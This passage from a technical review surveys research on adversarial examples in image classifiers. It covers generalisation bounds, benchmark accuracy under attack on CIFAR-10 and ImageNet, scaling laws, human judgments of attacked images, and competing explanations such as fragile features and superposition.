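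The total is close to σ², which is correct. Nobody could compute this surrogate from real data, because doing so requires labels without noise, but the proof only requires that it exist.

Negrea and colleagues also study a classification problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. They keep part of the information about the training set, redraw the rest at random and retrain. Discarding a few bits is enough to restore uniform convergence.

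How much uniform convergence can explain with a surrogate depends on the problem. In the linear example above, the obvious surrogate keeps w₁ and sets w₂ to zero. It makes no errors on training or fresh data, so the last two brackets are zero. The first bracket then equals the original classifier's test error, and bounding it requires the direct Gaussian calculation. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same simplified classifier, and their theorem shows that its uniform bound cannot be extended to the original one. Negrea and colleagues agree that the method divides generalisation into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that needs other tools.

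### Bounds based on the distance to the boundary

Counting parameters or measuring weights ignores where a model's boundary lies, so a bound that uses the boundary's distance from the data might do better. The 2026 law for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues rests on such a bound. For models whose mean distance to the boundary is at least s, on inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, its main term is of order

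(1/s) · √(p/(nd))

A large distance can therefore make up for a large number of parameters. Von Berg and colleagues say it remains open whether this avoids the problem Nagarajan and Kolter found.

The new bound can't explain generalisation on the spheres. It works through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels, and it limits the gap between training and test error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument covers every bound of this type. Their network had about 100 million weights and 65,536 training points in 1,000 dimensions, and a boundary halfway between the spheres is 0.05 from the data. With these values, and leaving out constants, the bound's main term is about 25, and anything above 1 is useless.

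Conversely, if the bound is small for some set of models and some distribution, then a typical training set can't have an equally likely counterpart that the model trained on it gets entirely wrong. A large enough distance to the boundary would therefore rule out the failure, but at the usual network sizes either the distance or the dataset would have to be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network with 36 million parameters, √(p/(nd)) is about 0.5, so s would have to be well above 0.5 on the scale where isoperimetry holds, even before accounting for constants.

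Nagarajan's thesis also describes a way to estimate test error without any such bound. The method is to train the same type of network twice on the same task, changing a random element such as the initial weights, and count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, the disagreement rate was close to the test error. The thesis proves that the disagreement rate and the test error are equal on average if the networks' combined votes are well calibrated, meaning that a class with 70% of the votes is right 70% of the time. The disagreement rate predicts how often a network will fail on fresh images, but it doesn't explain why training produced a network that fails so rarely. It also doesn't measure errors that appear only under a chosen perturbation, since the unlabelled images are ordinary ones.

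## Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2013, two groups showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make a trained classifier get it wrong. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient of a classifier's score to alter inputs such as handwritten digits until they were misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues made deep networks misclassify photographs by changing them too slightly for a person to see, and found that images altered to cause errors in one network often caused errors in others. Accuracy under attack has risen greatly since then, but the best network for CIFAR-10 still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images when they are attacked.

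### Accuracy under the standard attacks

Most published figures come from *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It excludes networks whose output for the same input can vary and networks that run an optimisation for each input, because these defences often just make errors harder for gradient attacks to find. It tests every network with AutoAttack and also records the results of any stronger attack. Attacks can miss errors, so these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues had 62.5% robust accuracy in their own tests and 59.53% in *RobustBench*.

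The table lists successive records on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate. An ordinary network in the same collection has 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one.

| Year | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network is still the state of the art, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, seemed to raise the 2024 network's accuracy under attack to 75.28%, but the RobustBench leaderboard shows that a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%.

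ImageNet tests usually allow each coordinate to change by up to 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% as the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, for a network with 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. This network also uses MeanSparse, so a stronger attack might lower the figure. The 4/255 limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit, but changing all 150,528 coordinates by that amount gives an L2 length of 6.1, compared with 1.74 for the largest change allowed on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores therefore aren't directly comparable, and the resolution experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size matters too.

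Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% accuracy without an attack, while the best ordinary network reaches 91.0%, but differences in design account for part of this larger gap.

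### Compute, model size and generated images

The 2024 record came from a study of how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted the test loss with the formula

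loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so poor images make extra data less useful and also raise the final loss.

With good images, the best network size N and number of training images D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is about three times as large and is trained on about three times as many images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The number is higher partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions, and partly because every training step includes a ten-step attack.

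The formula showed that earlier networks had been too large for their training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, to train a network with 79 million, and raised accuracy under attack from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record of 73.71% took more than 10²¹ operations and 300 million different generated images.

They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The prediction extrapolates to nearly a billion times the compute of their largest run, and all the data come from one family of networks and one training method. It is good evidence that scaling up that method is impractical, but much weaker evidence that other methods can't exceed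 90%.

Certified accuracy also rises with more data. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that, for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points. This rate can't continue for long, since ten doublings would add 50 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* finds that the gains from more data eventually shrink if the network stays the same size, and suggests that the lower quality of generated images may be partly responsible.

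The diffusion models that generate the images learn to remove noise, and their internal features can also help train classifiers. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to match these features as well as the labels, which gave small but consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. A linear classifier that used only the diffusion model's features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but much less well than an adversarially trained one.

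Larger models seem to be more robust even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, this figure is an average over random perturbations, masks laid over the image and common kinds of image damage, none of which involves searching for the worst small perturbation. Earlier noise tests showed that a network can do well on random changes and still fail under every attack.

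### What people see in the attacked images

Perfect accuracy on attacked images might be the wrong target, because some perturbations change what a picture shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team labeled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they chose the original label for about 64% of the images, an accuracy 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, human accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

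The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few viewers could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, most viewers made the same mistake as the network, since the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. Standard tests count all of these as errors because they use the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label whatever the altered picture shows. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

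The human estimate is close to the predicted plateau of 90%, but this is weak support for a common limit. The estimate comes from only three viewers, and the attack targeted a network rather than the viewers. The calculation also assumes that people are right whenever the network is, so the human figure could not have been below the network's 73.71%.

Invalid images are consistent with the separation between CIFAR-10 classes measured by Yang and colleagues, who compared real images with one another. Attacked images lie between real ones, where a picture can look ambiguous. A classifier that assigns each attacked image to the nearest class could still give the original label when a person would not.

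### Fragile features that generalise

Errors near an image could come from accidents of training or from patterns that really do help to classify new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to tell these apart:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
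3. Label the perturbed image with the new class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog may have the label "cat".
4. Train a second network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, nearly all of the training labels look wrong. When the new classes were random, the second network still had 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. When a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one, so that all dog images were assigned the same other class, its accuracy was 43.7%.

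The linear case with 10,000 weak features shows how this can happen. Shifting each feature by 0.04 toward the other class turns an input into a typical member of that class. A classifier trained on shifted inputs with swapped labels therefore learns the correct rule and is 97.7% accurate on ordinary inputs.

The example can also include a strong feature that equals +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A shift of 0.04 hardly changes it, so after the labels are swapped, the feature points to the wrong class in every training example. A classifier that relied on the strong feature would get every ordinary test input wrong. The 43.7% result therefore means the second network often relied on fragile patterns even though the robust ones contradicted them.

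Overfitting would have given a different result. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, part of the classifier's weights is a sum of the noise in its training inputs. A perturbation along that part changes the classifier's answer but has nothing to do with the true classes, so a second classifier that learned from such perturbations would do no better than chance on fresh inputs. At least some of the errors near CIFAR-10 images must therefore come from patterns that generalise.

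The same team built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on this set in the ordinary way were fairly robust on CIFAR-10. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude that no standard ingredient of training, such as the network design or the optimiser, causes the vulnerability on every dataset.

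### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiment with the team's replies. Gabriel Goh objected that robust features can leak into the dataset with random labels. In the example above, the strong feature shifts by 0.04 towards the new label. When the labels are random, the feature's original value is unrelated to them, so the shift leaves a faint correlation that a network could learn from. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that this can happen and replied that they had built the fixed-rule dataset to exclude such leakage. In that dataset the robust features still indicate the old class, so they can only lower the second network's accuracy.

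Goh also pointed out that a feature might combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, in which case an attack would reverse only the useless part. The reply was that a network trained on the fixed-rule dataset would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images, which didn't happen.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are accidents. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and new networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful. On an artificial dataset of squares, ordinary networks became vulnerable only with label noise or overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of error exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They added that the result strengthens the link between perturbations that transfer and features that generalise. The relabelling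 experiment doesn't measure what share of nearby errors comes from each cause.

Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was simply copying the first one through its labels, and showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels. For example, a moderately accurate network may label a horse on a green background "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is the process they had in mind, because copying the first network's features improves accuracy only if those features are useful.

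Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explained how a perturbation can carry so much information. They studied networks with one hidden layer and training inputs at right angles to one another. A perturbation against such a network is a weighted sum of its training inputs, much like the one Vardi and colleagues used. Each perturbed image therefore contains a faint mixture of many training images, with signs that favour the new class. With random labels, the visible pictures largely cancel out over the whole dataset, while the faint mixtures all point the same way. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a network can learn from these mixtures to classify ordinary inputs. Photographs are far from at right angles to one another, so the theorem offers a mechanism but doesn't predict the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

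### The region assigned to each class

Another explanation concerns the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. On CIFAR-10, it contains every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including images that look like static.

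To sample the set, they start from an image of random static, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then change the image in small steps that raise the probability of the class, keep the pixel values within range, and stop at the first image that passes 0.9. After collecting up to a million images per class, they compute the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

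where D is the number of coordinates and the λs are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in a single direction and D if they vary equally in all directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real images of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for real images.

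Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so that any image is close to every class. They illustrate this with a solid ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre. The mean squared distance to it from a random point in the cube is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6. The D − d directions outside the ellipsoid contribute 1/6 each, which gives the first term. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts. In their simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 at full dimension.

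They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower participation ratios, about 250 for the most robust. The distance from static to the sampled set was greater for networks with lower ratios. Distances from real images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. They concluded that solving adversarial examples requires networks whose sets have dimensions as low as those of human concepts.

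A weakness of this argument is that a set's dimension doesn't determine its volume. If a network's output is continuous, any nonempty set of this kind contains a small ball, so strictly speaking it has all 3,072 dimensions however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not how large the set is. A box with sides of length 0.9 has the same ratio as the whole cube but only 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume. The ellipsoid formula also depends on size. At full dimension, it gives a squared distance of about 310 when R is 5 and zero when R is above 22.6. Even the simulated squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of 7, about four times the longest perturbation allowed under the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

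The sampling method is a bigger problem, because the participation ratio may reflect the starting static more than the network. A million images of pure static, with no steps towards any class, would have an estimated ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's samples had a ratio of 3,060, which is what we would expect if they were the starting images with tiny changes.

The initial noise can also produce the correlation with robustness. Suppose the steps always move an image within the same 100 directions, the moves average to zero, and only their length differs between networks.

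| Mean squared length of the move | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3,039 |
| 50 | 1,713 |
| 600 | 197 |

The ratio falls by a factor of 15 even though the number of directions stays the same. Salvatore and colleagues measured squared distances from near zero for ordinary networks to about 600 for the networks with the lowest ratios. Robust networks require longer moves almost by definition, so their lower ratio doesn't show that low dimension causes robustness.

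For most networks the samples looked like static, but a network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses. This observation doesn't depend on the ratio. The steps had turned static into pictures of animals, so this network's classification of those animals was closer to a person's.

That similarity has limits. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each picture showed. Each network agreed with people on about half of the pictures made to make it disagree with another network. The average over the four had to be exactly 50%, because every human answer matched one of the two networks and contradicted the other. One network could still have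 agreed with people more often than the others, but none stood out.

The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not match people's answers significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and these pictures could lie farther away.

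### Neurons shared by several features

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. This is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that these overlaps are a major cause of adversarial examples.

Suppose 100 neurons store 1,000 features, each as a random direction of length 1. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.08, so a change in one feature also slightly changes the reading of another. An attacker who changes 999 features by 0.01 each, always in the harmful direction, shifts the reading of the remaining feature by about 0.8. Random changes of the same size shift it by only about 0.03. If every feature had its own neuron, neither set of changes would affect that reading. The small effects add up as they do in a linear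 classifier with many small weights, but here the weights are overlaps that arise because there are fewer neurons than features.

In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the overlap. They also found that adversarial training changed the overlap in ResNet18, but this does not show that reducing overlap makes an image network robust.

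Huang and colleagues used this framework to study their own networks. Training on generated images and matching the classifier's features to a diffusion model's both made the classifier's features easier to separate and improved its robustness. This is consistent with the theory, but either change could have improved robustness in some other way.

Overlap could also help explain the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A pattern useful for one class may affect the score of another because the two share neurons. However, a second network would learn little about real images from perturbations that exploit only an accidental overlap in the first. The relabelling results therefore require either that the perturbations also contain useful patterns or that different networks tend to arrange their features similarly.

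### Models that take images and text

CLIP, which is trained on captions instead of fixed class labels, also has this problem. It turns images and texts into vectors and scores how well they match. Salvatore and colleagues started from static and searched for images whose similarity to a prompt was at least 0.6. All the images they found still looked like static. For "a photo of a cat" with images of 32 × 32 pixels, the participation ratio was 2,650 out of a possible 3,072. At 224 × 224 pixels, it was above 135,000 for real descriptions and about the same for a meaningless string of letters.

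The doubts about the participation ratio apply here too. The threshold is also unusual, since real photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with simple prompts, and static reaches about 0.25. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore outside the set that is supposed to represent cats. But the experiment shows that, by CLIP's measure, slightly altered static can match a description far better than a real photograph does.

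Bartoldson and colleagues also gave GPT-4, a 2023 model that accepts images and text, the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network. It labelled 44% of them correctly, compared with 64% for the three people. The attack had targeted a different network, so an attack on GPT-4 itself would probably have lowered its score further. They reported no score for GPT-4 on the unaltered images, so the images' small size, rather than the perturbations, may explain some of its mistakes.

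All of these measurements involve perturbing images. Distance bounds don't carry over directly to text, because text is made of separate words or word fragments and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Replacing a single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.
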